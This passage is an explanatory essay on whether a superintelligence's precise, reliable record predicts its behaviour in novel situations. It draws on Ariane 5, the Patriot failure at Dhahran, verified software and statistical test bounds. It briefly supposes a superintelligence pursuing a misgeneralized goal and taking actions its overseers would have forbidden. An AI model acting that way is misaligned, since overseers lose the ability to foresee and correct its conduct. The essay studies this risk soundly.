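# Does a superintelligence's precision and reliability mean it will behave predictably in novel situations?

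## What the question asks and what its terms mean

A superintelligence's precision and reliability don't necessarily mean it will behave predictably in novel situations. A superintelligence is an AI system that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive domains. It could do its usual tasks precisely and reliably for years and still do something nobody expected in a situation unlike those its developers trained and tested it in. Precision and reliability describe performance under particular conditions. They can be good evidence about performance under other conditions, especially similar ones, but they don't guarantee it.

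*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, by the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), traces the idea of superintelligence, which is older than the word, to I. J. Good, a colleague of Alan Turing. In 1965 Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that would far surpass any person at every intellectual activity, including the design of machines. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave "superintelligence" its standard definition in 2014: an intellect that greatly outperforms humans "in virtually all domains of interest". No superintelligence exists to test, so the available evidence comes from existing machines and AI systems, and applying it to a superintelligence requires a separate argument.

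### Precision, accuracy, reliability and robustness

Suppose a thermometer's readings repeat to within 0.01 degrees Celsius. Its maker calibrated it against a reference instrument between 0 and 40 degrees and never tested it outside that range.

Precision is how closely repeated outputs agree with one another. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), which maintains the international vocabulary of measurement, limits *measurement precision* to agreement between repeated measurements of the same or similar objects "under specified conditions". If a thermometer gives ten readings of the same 25-degree bath that agree to a hundredth of a degree, it is precise, even if its scale has slipped and every reading is 3 degrees too high. The slipped thermometer is inaccurate, because accuracy (JCGM's *measurement accuracy*) is closeness to the true value. For AI systems, accuracy often means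 the share of tasks that a system does correctly.

The same distinction appears in tests of AI agents, which are programs that pursue a goal through a series of actions such as running code or changing records. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) run an agent on the same task several times and score its consistency as $(2p-1)^2$, where $p$ is its success rate. An agent that succeeds every time scores 1, one that succeeds nine times in ten scores 0.64, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. An agent that fails every time also scores 1, because its outcomes, like the slipped thermometer's readings, agree with one another.

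Reliability adds the requirement that the system do its job and keep doing it. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which sets standards for electrical and electronic equipment, defines reliability in *reliability of an item* (2023) as the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and "under given conditions". These conditions include the mode of operation, the stress on the item, its environment and its maintenance. A companion IEC entry, *reliability* (2015), expresses this ability as the probability of performing as required over a time interval, under the same conditions.

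According to *Reliability (glossary)* (2025), in the Systems Engineering Body of Knowledge (SEBoK), an online reference work for engineers, anyone making a reliability claim must state the function, the operating conditions, what counts as a failure, and the time scale. For the thermometer, a complete claim might be that, with probability 0.99, it will read within 0.05 degrees of the true temperature for one year in water between 0 and 40 degrees, with any larger error counting as a failure. If someone puts the thermometer into water at 90 degrees, the claim doesn't apply, so even a large error there wouldn't make it false.

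At 90 degrees, the user would need robustness, which means acceptable behaviour when conditions differ from those of training and testing. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), similarly links reliability to "the conditions of expected use" and extends robustness to uses that nobody anticipated at the start. NIST also includes limiting harm to people when a system operates in an unexpected setting as part of robustness. On this view, a thermometer that showed an error message at 90 degrees would deserve some credit for robustness, even though it had stopped measuring.

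Suppose a thermometer is moved to hotter water, where it reads 84.31 ten times in a row and shows no error message, but the reading is wrong. The thermometer is still precise but no longer accurate. The user could not detect the error from the ten matching readings, and may well find them reassuring.

Rabanser and colleagues use "reliability" more broadly, to cover consistency, robustness and predictability, and average the three into one score. A system that is reliable in this sense has already coped with some changes in conditions, such as reworded instructions, reordered data fields and tools that time out. That makes its record more informative than the thermometer's. But once a change has been tested, it counts as a tested condition, and the question remains for changes that haven't been.

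### Training, testing and distribution shift

A thermometer's maker knows the physical rule by which it works, but the developers of a modern AI system usually start with a collection of examples and a program with a great many adjustable numbers. Training is an automatic process that changes these numbers, bit by bit, until the program's outputs on the examples come close to the desired ones, so the finished system follows a procedure that nobody wrote down.

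Developers then test the system on examples they held back. The international standard on AI vocabulary, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), requires test data to be entirely separate from training data. Otherwise, a system could do well by storing the answers to examples it had already processed.

So a good test score does show that a system can handle examples it has not met before. These examples are new only in a limited sense, however. Training and test examples normally come from the same distribution, meaning the same range of situations, each occurring about as often. For the thermometer, the equivalent is a test at 17.3 degrees, a temperature that the maker never used when correcting the scale but which lies well inside the range. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, describes the shared distribution as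 a "contract" that the standard account of learning assumes. While the contract holds, the average error on a large enough sample approaches the average error to expect in use. (Even then there are statistical limits to what a finite test can establish about rare failures.)

Distribution shift is a breach of the contract: a difference between the situations in training or testing and those that the system meets in use. If $P(X,Y)$ stands for how often an input $X$ occurs together with the correct answer $Y$, there is a shift whenever

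$$P_{\text{train}}(X,Y) \neq P_{\text{use}}(X,Y).$$

Two kinds of change can produce this inequality, and *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) illustrates both. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct answer for any given input stays the same. For example, an image classifier trained on photographs of dogs sitting in front of grass receives a photograph of a dog in a raincoat against a dark background. The correct answer is still "dog", but the classifier may have come to rely on the grass. In semantic shift, or concept shift, the relation between inputs and correct answers changes. For example, a classifier that sorts pictures into cats and dogs receives a picture of a fox, and neither of its two answers is correct.

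Inputs can become unfamiliar at the same time as their relation to the outcome changes. Tamang and colleagues mention models that predict electricity demand from the time of use, temperature and humidity, and that fail as the climate changes and renewable energy spreads. A warmer climate brings inputs that were rare in the historical data, while rooftop solar panels change the demand on the grid for a given hour and weather.

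More can change for an agent, because its actions affect what it encounters next. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers systems that learn by trial and error from rewards. For these systems, a new situation may differ from training in where the agent starts, what it can observe, how the world responds to its actions, how it earns reward, or several of these together. The label "out of distribution" does not specify which of these has changed. An agent's success in one kind of unfamiliar situation may therefore be very little evidence of how it will do in another.

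A novel situation is one that training and testing did not cover, or covered too thinly to be informative. Not every distribution shift brings novel situations. For example, a hospital may start to treat more elderly patients and fewer young ones, but its AI system's training data may already include plenty of both. A situation can also be novel in practice even though it belonged to the training distribution, if it was so rare that the training data contained few or no examples of it.

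### Three senses of predictability

Predictability is how well an observer can foresee a system's behaviour, so it depends on the observer as well as on the system. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) builds this into a definition. In simplified form, the unpredictability of a system's results is

$$\mathbb{Q} = \min_{\hat{p} \in \mathcal{F}_b} \mathbb{E}\left[S(\hat{p}, v)\right],$$

where $v$ is how well the system actually did, $\hat{p}$ is a forecast of that, $S$ is a penalty for bad forecasts, and $\mathcal{F}_b$ is the set of forecasting methods that an observer can afford with a budget $b$ of data, computing power and so on. Unpredictability is the average penalty that remains when the observer uses the best affordable method. Some of it may be pure chance: for a biased coin that lands heads 70% of the time, even the ideal forecast has an average squared error of 0.21. The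 rest reflects the observer's limits. That part deserves attention where a superintelligence is concerned, since its human observers would by definition be much less capable than the system they were trying to forecast.

A prediction can also be about a system's actions, their result, or its failures. Passengers setting out for the mountains in rain and fog, in a self-driving car that chooses its own route, might want to foresee its actions, such as which roads it will take and when it will brake. They might only want to foresee the result, which is whether they will arrive safely. Or they might want to foresee failure, which means knowing what kind of trip is likely to get the car into trouble.

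Systems can perform equally well on average and still differ in how predictable they are. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* compares six imaginary driving systems that all have an average performance of 62.5%. One does worse as roads get more winding, and another as fog thickens. For two more, an observer needs to know both conditions to make a good forecast. The last two succeed and fail in no simple pattern. An owner of the car that struggles on winding roads can keep it on straight ones, but an owner of one of the last two can't plan around its failures. The paper calls the conditions under which an observer can forecast acceptable operation a "validity envelope". A system with a known envelope can be useful without being robust. The thermometer is an example if its label gives the range 0 to 40, because a user who reads the label can foresee that the thermometer may go wrong at 90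 degrees and will use another one.

Rabanser and colleagues use "predictability" to mean roughly that failures can be foreseen, with the agent itself making the forecast. They ask whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, a property called calibration. A calibrated agent succeeds on about 80% of the tasks for which it reports 80% confidence. Rabanser and colleagues prefer a system whose failures people can foresee to one that fails less often but without warning. This preference is surely right when a user can step in before the failure, but less obviously right when nobody can.

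Results can also be predictable while actions are not. If a system always achieves the best possible outcome, then, as *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* points out, the unpredictability of its results falls to zero: an observer who forecasts "success" every time is never wrong. The observer may have no idea how the system will bring the success about. (The same holds for a system that always fails as badly as possible. Predictability on its own isn't a virtue.)

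### The inference as an argument

With these terms in place, the reasoning behind the question looks like this:

1. The system has been precise and reliable where people have tried it.
2. Whatever produced that performance will produce equally good performance in novel situations.
3. A system that performs well in a novel situation does what its overseers expect there.

Therefore the system will behave predictably in novel situations.

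The conclusion follows if all three premises are true. The first is documented. It holds for the thermometer between 0 and 40 degrees, but the second premise fails at 90, so nobody would accept this argument about thermometers in general.

A superintelligence seems different. It outperforms the best humans in nearly every cognitive domain, and capable humans cope rather well with unfamiliar situations. A machine that failed whenever conditions changed would not meet the definition of a superintelligence. So anyone who accepts that a system is a superintelligence also seems to accept premise 2, that the system is competent in new situations.

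This argument has some force, since a superintelligence would probably handle unfamiliar cases better than a classifier trained only on cats and dogs. But the definition is too weak to establish premise 2. It compares the system with humans domain by domain, and a domain such as medicine contains an enormous number of possible cases. A system could have far better results than any doctor over a million patients and still go badly wrong on one unusual kind of patient. The phrase "virtually all domains" also allows for some domains in which the system does not outperform humans. Even a stricter definition could not rule out failure entirely because, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel note, no finite entity could succeed at every possible goal in every possible environment.

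The definition also covers only a system's ability, not the goal to which the system applies it. A system might remain fully competent in a new situation but pursue a goal that matched its developers' intentions only during training. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization.

In practice, the bigger difficulty may be evidence. Overseers would have to infer that a system is a superintelligence from its performance in the situations where they had tried it, and that inference would include its competence in situations where they had not. Deriving premise 2 from the definition assumes that they have already justified this inference.

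Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that real systems will fit the definition. They expect AI to remain a "strange intelligence", superhuman in some areas and subhuman in others. Even within a single area, it would mix superhuman insight with mistakes that few humans would make. They take intelligence to be the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and they argue that goals and environments vary so much that any weighting of them into a single score would be arbitrary. Even if people who do well on one kind of mental task tend to do well on others, a system with a very different internal design might not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "jagged" for similar unevenness in present systems, and "evaluation gap" for the tendency of systems to do better in controlled tests than in real use.

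A defender of the argument can reply that a strange intelligence with serious gaps is not a superintelligence, so its failures don't count against the claim. That is a fair point about the word, but it keeps premise 2 true only by applying it to fewer systems, perhaps to none that anyone will build. The strange-intelligence view is itself a forecast based on current architectures, and future systems could have more even abilities than its proponents expect. The view also implies that a bizarre error on an easy task does not show that a system lacks great general ability.

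Premise 3 does not follow from premise 2, because most hard problems have more than one good solution. Overseers who rightly expect a good result may still be surprised by the actions that lead to it, possibly including some they would have forbidden had they thought of them.

### What "necessarily" means here

The claim that precision and reliability necessarily lead to predictable behaviour in novel situations allows no exceptions, so one possible counterexample refutes it, even an unlikely one. Two superintelligences could behave identically in every situation anyone has tried but differ in an untried one, where the first does what its overseers expect and the second does not. Both would have the same record of precision and reliability, and both would meet the definition of superintelligence, which does not require good behaviour in every case. That record is equally compatible with expected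 and unexpected behaviour, so it can't guarantee the expected kind.

This answers the question as worded, but a record of reliability can be evidence without being a guarantee. By the same reasoning, a bridge that has carried traffic for fifty years might fail tomorrow, and people are still right to drive across it. The evidence from a record can be strong, weak or nearly worthless, and its strength matters more than the lack of a guarantee to anyone deciding whether to rely on a system.

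How strong it is depends a lot on how the new situation differs from the old ones and on what produced the good performance. Suppose the thermometer measures the electrical resistance of a metal wire, which changes smoothly with temperature well beyond 40 degrees. An engineer who knows this has good grounds to expect only a small error at 45 degrees, weaker grounds at 90, and none at a temperature that melts the solder. Someone who has only the past readings can't tell these cases apart.

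## Engineered systems that worked as specified and failed when conditions changed

Premise 2 was that whatever has made a system perform well so far will make it perform equally well in novel situations. Conventional software, which people write line by line, is a favourable test of this premise. It normally produces exactly the same output from the same input, which is about as precise as a machine can be. When a program fails, investigators can also read the code, rerun it and find the instruction responsible, which is much harder with a system that learned its procedure from examples.

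### Ariane 5 Flight 501

The European launcher Ariane 5 first flew on 4 June 1996. Within 40 seconds of the ignition command, it veered off course, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to guidance software that had worked well on its predecessor, Ariane 4.

Both launchers measured their orientation and movement with an inertial reference system, a unit of gyroscopes and accelerometers with its own computer. The unit sent its results to the main computer, which swivelled the engine nozzles to keep the rocket on course. Ariane 5 carried two units with identical hardware and software, so that one could take over if the other failed.

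Part of the software aligned the unit before launch by working out which way was down and which way was north while the rocket stood still. Its results meant nothing after lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. On earlier Arianes, this let the launch team restart a countdown that had stopped in its last few seconds without repeating the alignment, which takes 45 minutes or more. Launch teams used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need it. The board presumed that the engineers kept it because they thought it unwise to change software that worked.

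The failure then went as follows, with times counted from the ignition command:

1. The alignment function calculated a quantity called horizontal bias, which depends on the rocket's horizontal velocity. It stored the result as a 64-bit floating-point number, a format with room for enormous values.
2. The program tried to convert this number into a 16-bit signed integer, which can't hold anything above 32,767. The number was too large, and the conversion caused an error.
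3. The specification required a unit to report any such error and shut down its processor. The backup unit did so at 36.7 seconds.
4. About 0.05 seconds later the active unit shut down for the same reason. The main computer had no working unit left to switch to.
5. The active unit sent out a diagnostic pattern, which the main computer processed as flight data. It swung the nozzles to their extreme position to correct a deviation that had not occurred.
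6. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel. At about 39 seconds the force of the air tore off the boosters, which triggered the self-destruct system.

The same code had been sound on Ariane 4 because the rocket's horizontal velocity stayed low enough in the first 40 seconds to keep horizontal bias safely below the limit. Ariane 5 accelerated harder at the start and built up horizontal velocity five times as fast.

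The engineers had checked every operation that might cause this type of error, found seven variables at risk, and protected four. They left the other three unprotected, including horizontal bias, partly to keep the computer's workload under a target of 80% and partly because they reasoned that these variables were either physically limited or had a large safety margin. That was true of horizontal bias on Ariane 4, although the board found that nobody had fully worked out which values it could take after lift-off.

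Engineers could not have found the problem from Ariane 4's flight record. The conversion works for every value up to the limit and fails just above it, so there was no gradual decline to notice. Another hundred successful Ariane 4 flights would have made the software's record more impressive without providing any information about how it would behave on a faster trajectory.

Precision did not prevent the failure either. The two units agreed with each other almost to the end, then both shut down because of the same oversized number. A second unit protects well against a random fault, such as a broken component, because the same fault is unlikely to hit both units at once, but it does not protect against a design error, which is present in every copy. The board criticised the Ariane programme for concentrating on random faults and for the view that "software should be considered correct until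 it is shown to be at fault", and favoured assuming that software is faulty until it is shown to be correct.

### The Patriot battery at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. A Patriot air-defence battery protecting the air base there failed to track the Scud and never fired at it. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), by the US General Accounting Office (GAO), attributes the failure to an error in how the battery's computer handled time.

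After the radar first detects a missile, the Patriot's computer predicts where the missile will appear next and searches only that area, called the range gate. The prediction depends on the missile's velocity and the time of the last detection. The system's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, so the computer had to multiply the count by 0.1 to get seconds.

Binary notation can't express one tenth exactly, just as decimal notation can't express one third. The digits run 0.000110011001100… without end. The Patriot's registers, where it held numbers during a calculation, had only 24 bits, so the computer cut the digits off. The stored value was too small by about one part in a million, or more exactly $2^{-20}$, according to the computer scientist Robert Skeel in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (1992). For each tick of the clock, the error was therefore

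$$0.1 \times 2^{-20} \approx 0.0000000954 \text{ seconds}.$$

In 100 hours the clock ticked $100 \times 3600 \times 10 = 3{,}600{,}000$ times, which gives a total error of

$$3{,}600{,}000 \times 0.0000000954 \approx 0.343 \text{ seconds}.$$

A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time. GAO's figures show how the range gate moved away from the target as the system kept running:

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
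|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

Skeel noticed a puzzle in this explanation. To predict a missile's position, the computer needs the time between two radar pulses, not the time on the clock. If both clock times are wrong by the same one part in a million, so is the interval between them, and that error is far too small to matter.

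Skeel traced the problem to changes that programmers had made for the Gulf War so that the Patriot could deal with fast ballistic missiles. They had added a more accurate way of converting the clock time, but they didn't use it in all of the half a dozen or so places that needed it. As a result, the computer subtracted a less accurate time from a more accurate one, so the errors no longer cancelled and the final result was worse than before the change.

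Shorter running times had hidden the problem. The Patriot's designers expected it to face aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about twice the speed of sound, and to move after a few hours at one location. After one hour, the range gate was only 7 metres off. Restarting the system, which took 60 to 90 seconds, also reset the clock to zero. In the Gulf, the Army generally kept its batteries in fixed positions, and the one at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours. Each hour was much like the one before, and the only new condition was the total running time, which is easy to overlook when listing what might change.

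Unlike the Ariane fault, this one gave some warning, because the error grew in proportion to running time. On 11 February the Army's Patriot office received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20% after 8 hours. The system loses a Scud when the shift reaches 50%, so the limit was about 20 hours. Officials confirmed the loss of accuracy and corrected the software, but they assumed other users weren't running their systems for so long, and they didn't calculate the limit. On 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

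So an observer with the right data could have foreseen this failure, even though the system's designers had not. (A correct clock would not have guaranteed an interception. Skeel mentions serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all.)

### Software with a mathematical proof

Test runs and past missions only show how a program handles inputs it has already received. In formal verification, engineers write a mathematical specification of what the program must do and prove that the code meets it, and another program checks each step of the proof. Such a proof covers every input the specification allows, including inputs nobody has tried, so it can support premise 2 in a way that a track record can't.

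However, the proof is about a mathematical model of the program and its surroundings. The model might assume, for example, that a network delivers every message exactly once. If the real network sometimes delivers one twice, the proof is still valid but no longer guarantees what the program will do.

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues looked for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes of systems that keep copies of the same data consistent across several computers. Eleven of the 16 bugs they found were in what they call the shim layer, which connects the verified code to the network, the disk and the operating system. Two were in specifications and three were in the verification tools.

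Many of the shim-layer bugs resemble the Ariane and Patriot faults. Chapar's algorithms assumed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates by a method that can lose or duplicate messages. If an old update arrived a second time, it could overwrite a newer one, so a user might see the reply to a request but not the request itself. In Verdi, a function generated from verified code crashed when a server that had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind tried to catch up. The function was logically correct, but it ran out of a type of memory that the proof did not cover.

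The other bugs weakened the guarantee itself. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of IronFleet so that it no longer filtered out duplicate requests, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers didn't accept that this was a bug, because in their view the specification was never meant to cover duplicates. A worse fault in one of IronFleet's tools meant that it could report any program as correct if the software that searched for proofs crashed.

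The proved parts did very well. Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking specifically for mistakes in the protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate, and found none. In a year of bug reports for four unverified systems in real use, they found 12 protocol bugs, with at least one in each system. They caution against comparing bug totals, since the unverified systems are larger and have far more features and users. Even so, such protocols are notoriously hard to program correctly, and finding no errors in three verified versions is impressive.

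Compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions, show much the same pattern. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, built Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. They translated each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler had made a mistake. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without warning.

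CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof, still had bugs. Six wrong-code bugs were in the front end, which first processes the source code and wasn't covered by the proof. Another two bugs came from the proof's model of a processor, which left out the size limit of a 16-bit field. CompCert could therefore generate an instruction containing a number too big for its field, like the one that stopped Ariane's guidance units. The next tool in the chain caught these instructions, as the developers had assumed it would.

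In CompCert's middle stages, which rearrange code to make it faster, Yang and colleagues found no bugs, although they found bugs there in all the other compilers. CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to some of the front end. Yang and colleagues spent about six years of processor time testing the version under development in early 2011 and couldn't get it to produce wrong code. They had no such result for any other compiler. (Csmith's programs did not use floating-point numbers, strings or recursion, so the search had limits of its own.)

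These results support a qualified version of premise 2. CompCert's good performance carried over to new random programs because its proof covered them too. Where the real processor or network differed from the model used in a proof, the proof no longer applied, and some of the bugs were there. An observer can't locate that boundary from a track record alone.

### Reliability without safety

A system can also stay within its specification and cause an accident. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has worked on software in dangerous systems for nearly 40 years. In her 2020 Communications of the ACM column, *Are You Sure Your Software Will Not Kill Anyone?*, she argues that reliability and safety are different properties and sometimes conflict. A gun is equally reliable in an empty desert and a crowded shopping mall, but firing it is safe only in the desert.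 She applies the same reasoning to the guidance software that was safe on Ariane 4 but contributed to an explosion on Ariane 5.

Some accidents happen even though every component works as intended. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes the loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander. When the spacecraft unfolded its landing legs during the descent, the movement produced stray signals. The software engineers had been told that such signals would mean the spacecraft had landed, so they had programmed it to switch off its engines when it detected them. It switched them off while still above the surface, and crashed. Nobody had allowed for the effect of the legs' movement on the software.

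Leveson's *System Safety in Computer-Controlled Automotive Systems* describes two more examples, both from military aircraft. One plane's computer kept the load balanced by releasing bombs and empty fuel tanks evenly from both sides. It did this even when the plane was upside down, and the bomb or tank would then dent the wing and roll off. An F-16's computer raised the landing gear on a test pilot's command while the plane was still on the runway, because the software didn't check for weight on the wheels. In both cases the software correctly followed its instructions in a situation they didn't cover.

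Leveson goes further, saying that none of the hundreds of software-related accidents she has seen happened because programmers wrongly implemented requirements that were correct, complete and safe. That may be slightly overstated. The Patriot's requirements did leave out long running times, but the programmers also failed to insert a routine in places that needed it, which looks like an ordinary programming mistake. Developers of dangerous systems also put a lot of work into checking code against its requirements, so we would expect flawed requirements to cause a disproportionate share of the accidents that still happen.

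She also reports that for virtually every accident she examined, someone had calculated beforehand that it could not or would not happen. A collection of accidents can't show how often such calculations are right, because it leaves out systems that never had an accident. But it does show that disasters can happen despite reassuring reliability figures. Leveson's explanation is that many of these calculations combine the failure rates of individual components, and therefore leave out accidents in which no component fails.

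### Were these only specification errors?

At least in the Ariane case, the system was reliable and people had specified it badly. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board blames "specification and design errors", and the guidance units shut down exactly as their specification required. A reliability claim applies only under given conditions, so the Ariane 5 accident didn't disprove any claim about the software's reliability on Ariane 4.

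But this is a reason to reject premise 2. The software was reliable on Ariane 4, so premise 1 was true of it, and it still failed on its first flight under different conditions, which the specification had not allowed for. A specification can only cover what its authors think of and decide to include, and a novel situation is, more or less by definition, one they didn't include.

Ariane 5's trajectory was new to the guidance software, but the engineers had the data and agreed to leave it out of the unit's specification. They had tested the unit thoroughly against other conditions, some harsher than they expected in flight. In simulations of a complete flight, however, a software model replaced the real units. The board concluded that a feasible ground test using the planned trajectory would have exposed the fault. Ariane is therefore an example of people overlooking a condition they knew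 about. There is no obvious test for a condition that nobody has imagined.

A better objection is that these programs lacked intelligence. A competent engineer who saw that horizontal bias was too large would have ignored it, because the rocket was already flying and no longer needed the alignment. A superintelligence would probably do the same, and it might well notice a drifting clock. The Ariane and Patriot failures don't suggest that a superintelligence would make these particular mistakes.

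That reply abandons the original inference, though, because it bases the prediction on the system's intelligence instead of its record of precision and reliability. It also assumes that the system will depart from its instructions when following them would be a mistake, and only then. Human operators already make such judgments, with mixed results. Dulac and colleagues mention many operators who prevented accidents by ignoring the prescribed procedures, while at Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant that had a serious accident in 1979, operators followed their instructions and made things worse. People usually judge rule-breaking only after seeing the result, praising the operators if it turned out well and punishing them for being unreliable if it turned out badly.

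## What tests can and cannot show about untested conditions

Ariane 4's guidance software had a clean record because no Ariane 4 flight produced a number that would have made it shut down. We can use statistics to work out how much confidence a clean record justifies and which assumptions that confidence depends on.

### What a clean record supports

Suppose a system completes $n$ independent trials without a failure, and let $p$ be its unknown probability of failing on any one trial. The chance of passing all $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. If $p$ were large, such a clean record would be very unlikely. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

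$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{which gives}\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If $n$ trials produce no failures, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) credits this formula to Hanley and recommends it, for $n$ above 30, to surgeons who have not yet had a particular complication. A surgeon with 100 operations and no deaths can claim with 95% confidence only that the death rate is below 3%. For a system with 10,000 runs and no failures, the limit is 0.03%. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

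This is a real guarantee, and it requires only a count of failures, not a theory of how the system works. However, it holds only if the cases in use come from the same distribution as the trials. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, insists on taking this condition literally. He gives the example of critical software with a maintenance mode, which a particular combination of inputs switches on and in which the software stops doing its normal job. The supplier's operating records usually contain no examples of this mode. If a customer's equipment occasionally produces that combination, the software will fail each time, even if every other input matches the records.

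A system's behavior can also depend on a condition that nobody has listed as an input. Ladkin describes a developer who had tried to avoid any dependence on GPS signals and assured assessors that the program had none. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly. Testing with GPS available would not have revealed this dependence, however long the program ran without failure.

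It can be unclear what counts as one trial. Ladkin argues that for an operating system, one trial would have to be everything that happens between start-up and shutdown, and hardly any such sequence occurs twice. He doesn't see how anyone could show that future sequences will have the same distribution as past ones. AI agents seem to present the same difficulty, since one task may consist of hundreds of steps, each depending on the earlier ones.

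### When some of the real cases are new

Now let a share $q$ of real use be novel, and suppose nobody knows anything about the system's performance there. Its failure rate on those cases could be anything up to 100%. If the rest of the cases still come from the tested distribution, the bound becomes

$$p_{\text{use}} \leq (1-q)\,\frac{3}{n} + q.$$

With 10,000 clean runs and $q$ = 1%, this is 0.99 × 0.03% + 1%, or about 1.03%. That is 34 times the original bound, and nearly all of it comes from the untested share. A million clean runs would lower the bound only to 1.0003%.

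The bound describes the worst case. The system might handle every novel case perfectly, but more tests of the familiar kind can't show that it will. To lower the bound much further, developers have to either make $q$ smaller by testing more kinds of situations or find other evidence about the novel cases.

They would also have to estimate $q$, which is hard because they can't count situations that nobody has thought of. For a superintelligence, 1% may be too low. People would presumably want a superintelligence partly for work that no human or machine has done before, and its own inventions could change the conditions in which it operates. If $q$ = 20%, the bound stays above 20% no matter how long the clean record is.

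There is a milder case, in which every situation in use also occurred in testing, but some have become more common. Let $w$ be the largest factor by which any situation's frequency has risen. For example, suppose a rare disease affected one in 1,000 of the patients on whom developers tested a diagnostic system, and the system then moves to a specialist clinic where one patient in 20 has it. The disease is 50 times as common there, so $w$ is 50 if nothing else has risen by more. At worst, all of the system's failures involve this disease, and its failure rate also rises by a factor of 50. So

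$$p_{\text{use}} \leq w \times \frac{3}{n},$$

which for 10,000 clean runs is 50 × 0.03% = 1.5%.

Shai Ben-David gives the general form of this result in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation* (2012). He uses the inverse of $w$, which is the smallest ratio between a situation's frequency in the old conditions and in the new. The result also requires that the correct response to each situation stay the same. He calls a limit on this ratio a rather strong assumption, and notes that learning the ratios may take unrealistically many examples from the new conditions. The bound is also useless for a system with an ordinary error rate. If the error rate in testing is 3% and $w$ is 50, the bound is 150%. If even one situation in use never occurred in testing, $w$ is infinite, and developers must treat that situation as part of the novel share $q$.

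### Failure rates too low to test for

Some systems need failure rates so low that testing can't establish them even when conditions don't change at all. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked this out at NASA. Critical software, such as the software that controls an aircraft, may have to keep the chance of failure to around one in a billion for a 10-hour mission, which means an average of about 10 billion hours between failures. They calculated how long engineers would have to wait, on average, for a single failure:

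| Copies running at once | Expected length of the test |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

One failure is also too few for a trustworthy estimate, so a proper test would take longer still.

One shortcut Butler and Finelli considered is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In an earlier experiment, the chance that a program would fail on a given input fell from 98% to under 0.1% as programmers removed six bugs. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last one alone would take about 340,000 years to show up.

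The other shortcut is to have three teams write separate versions of a program and use the output that most of them agree on. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, a given pair will fail together only about once in 10 billion hours. But if the teams tend to make the same mistakes, versions might fail together once in 10 million hours. Engineers could then test the system for 100 years and most likely never see two versions fail together. If they took this as proof of independence, they would overstate the system's reliability more than 300 times. When John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, versions did fail together much more often than independence would predict.

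Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise finds that the reliability anyone can claim on scientific grounds is "relatively modest". Butler and Finelli assumed that engineers could rarely afford to test more than ten copies of an expensive system, but an AI developer might run a million copies at once and complete 10 billion hours of testing in a little over a year. Butler and Finelli also allow that very low failure rates can be measurable for a system that makes few decisions, if engineers can test each decision quickly. So the amount of testing may be less of an obstacle for a superintelligence than it was for flight computers. Somebody would still have to recognise every failure, which could be hard when the work is beyond human experts. Testing a million copies on the same range of cases also provides no information about cases outside that range.

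### What a guarantee about new conditions would need

Computer scientists have studied what else, besides a good record, would justify confidence after a change of conditions. The best-known result comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. One of their examples is a spam filter that learns from the email of one group of users (the source domain, $S$) and then sorts the email of a new user (the target domain, $T$). Training picks the filter $h$ from a family $\mathcal{H}$ of possible filters. Leaving out a correction for limited data, the result is

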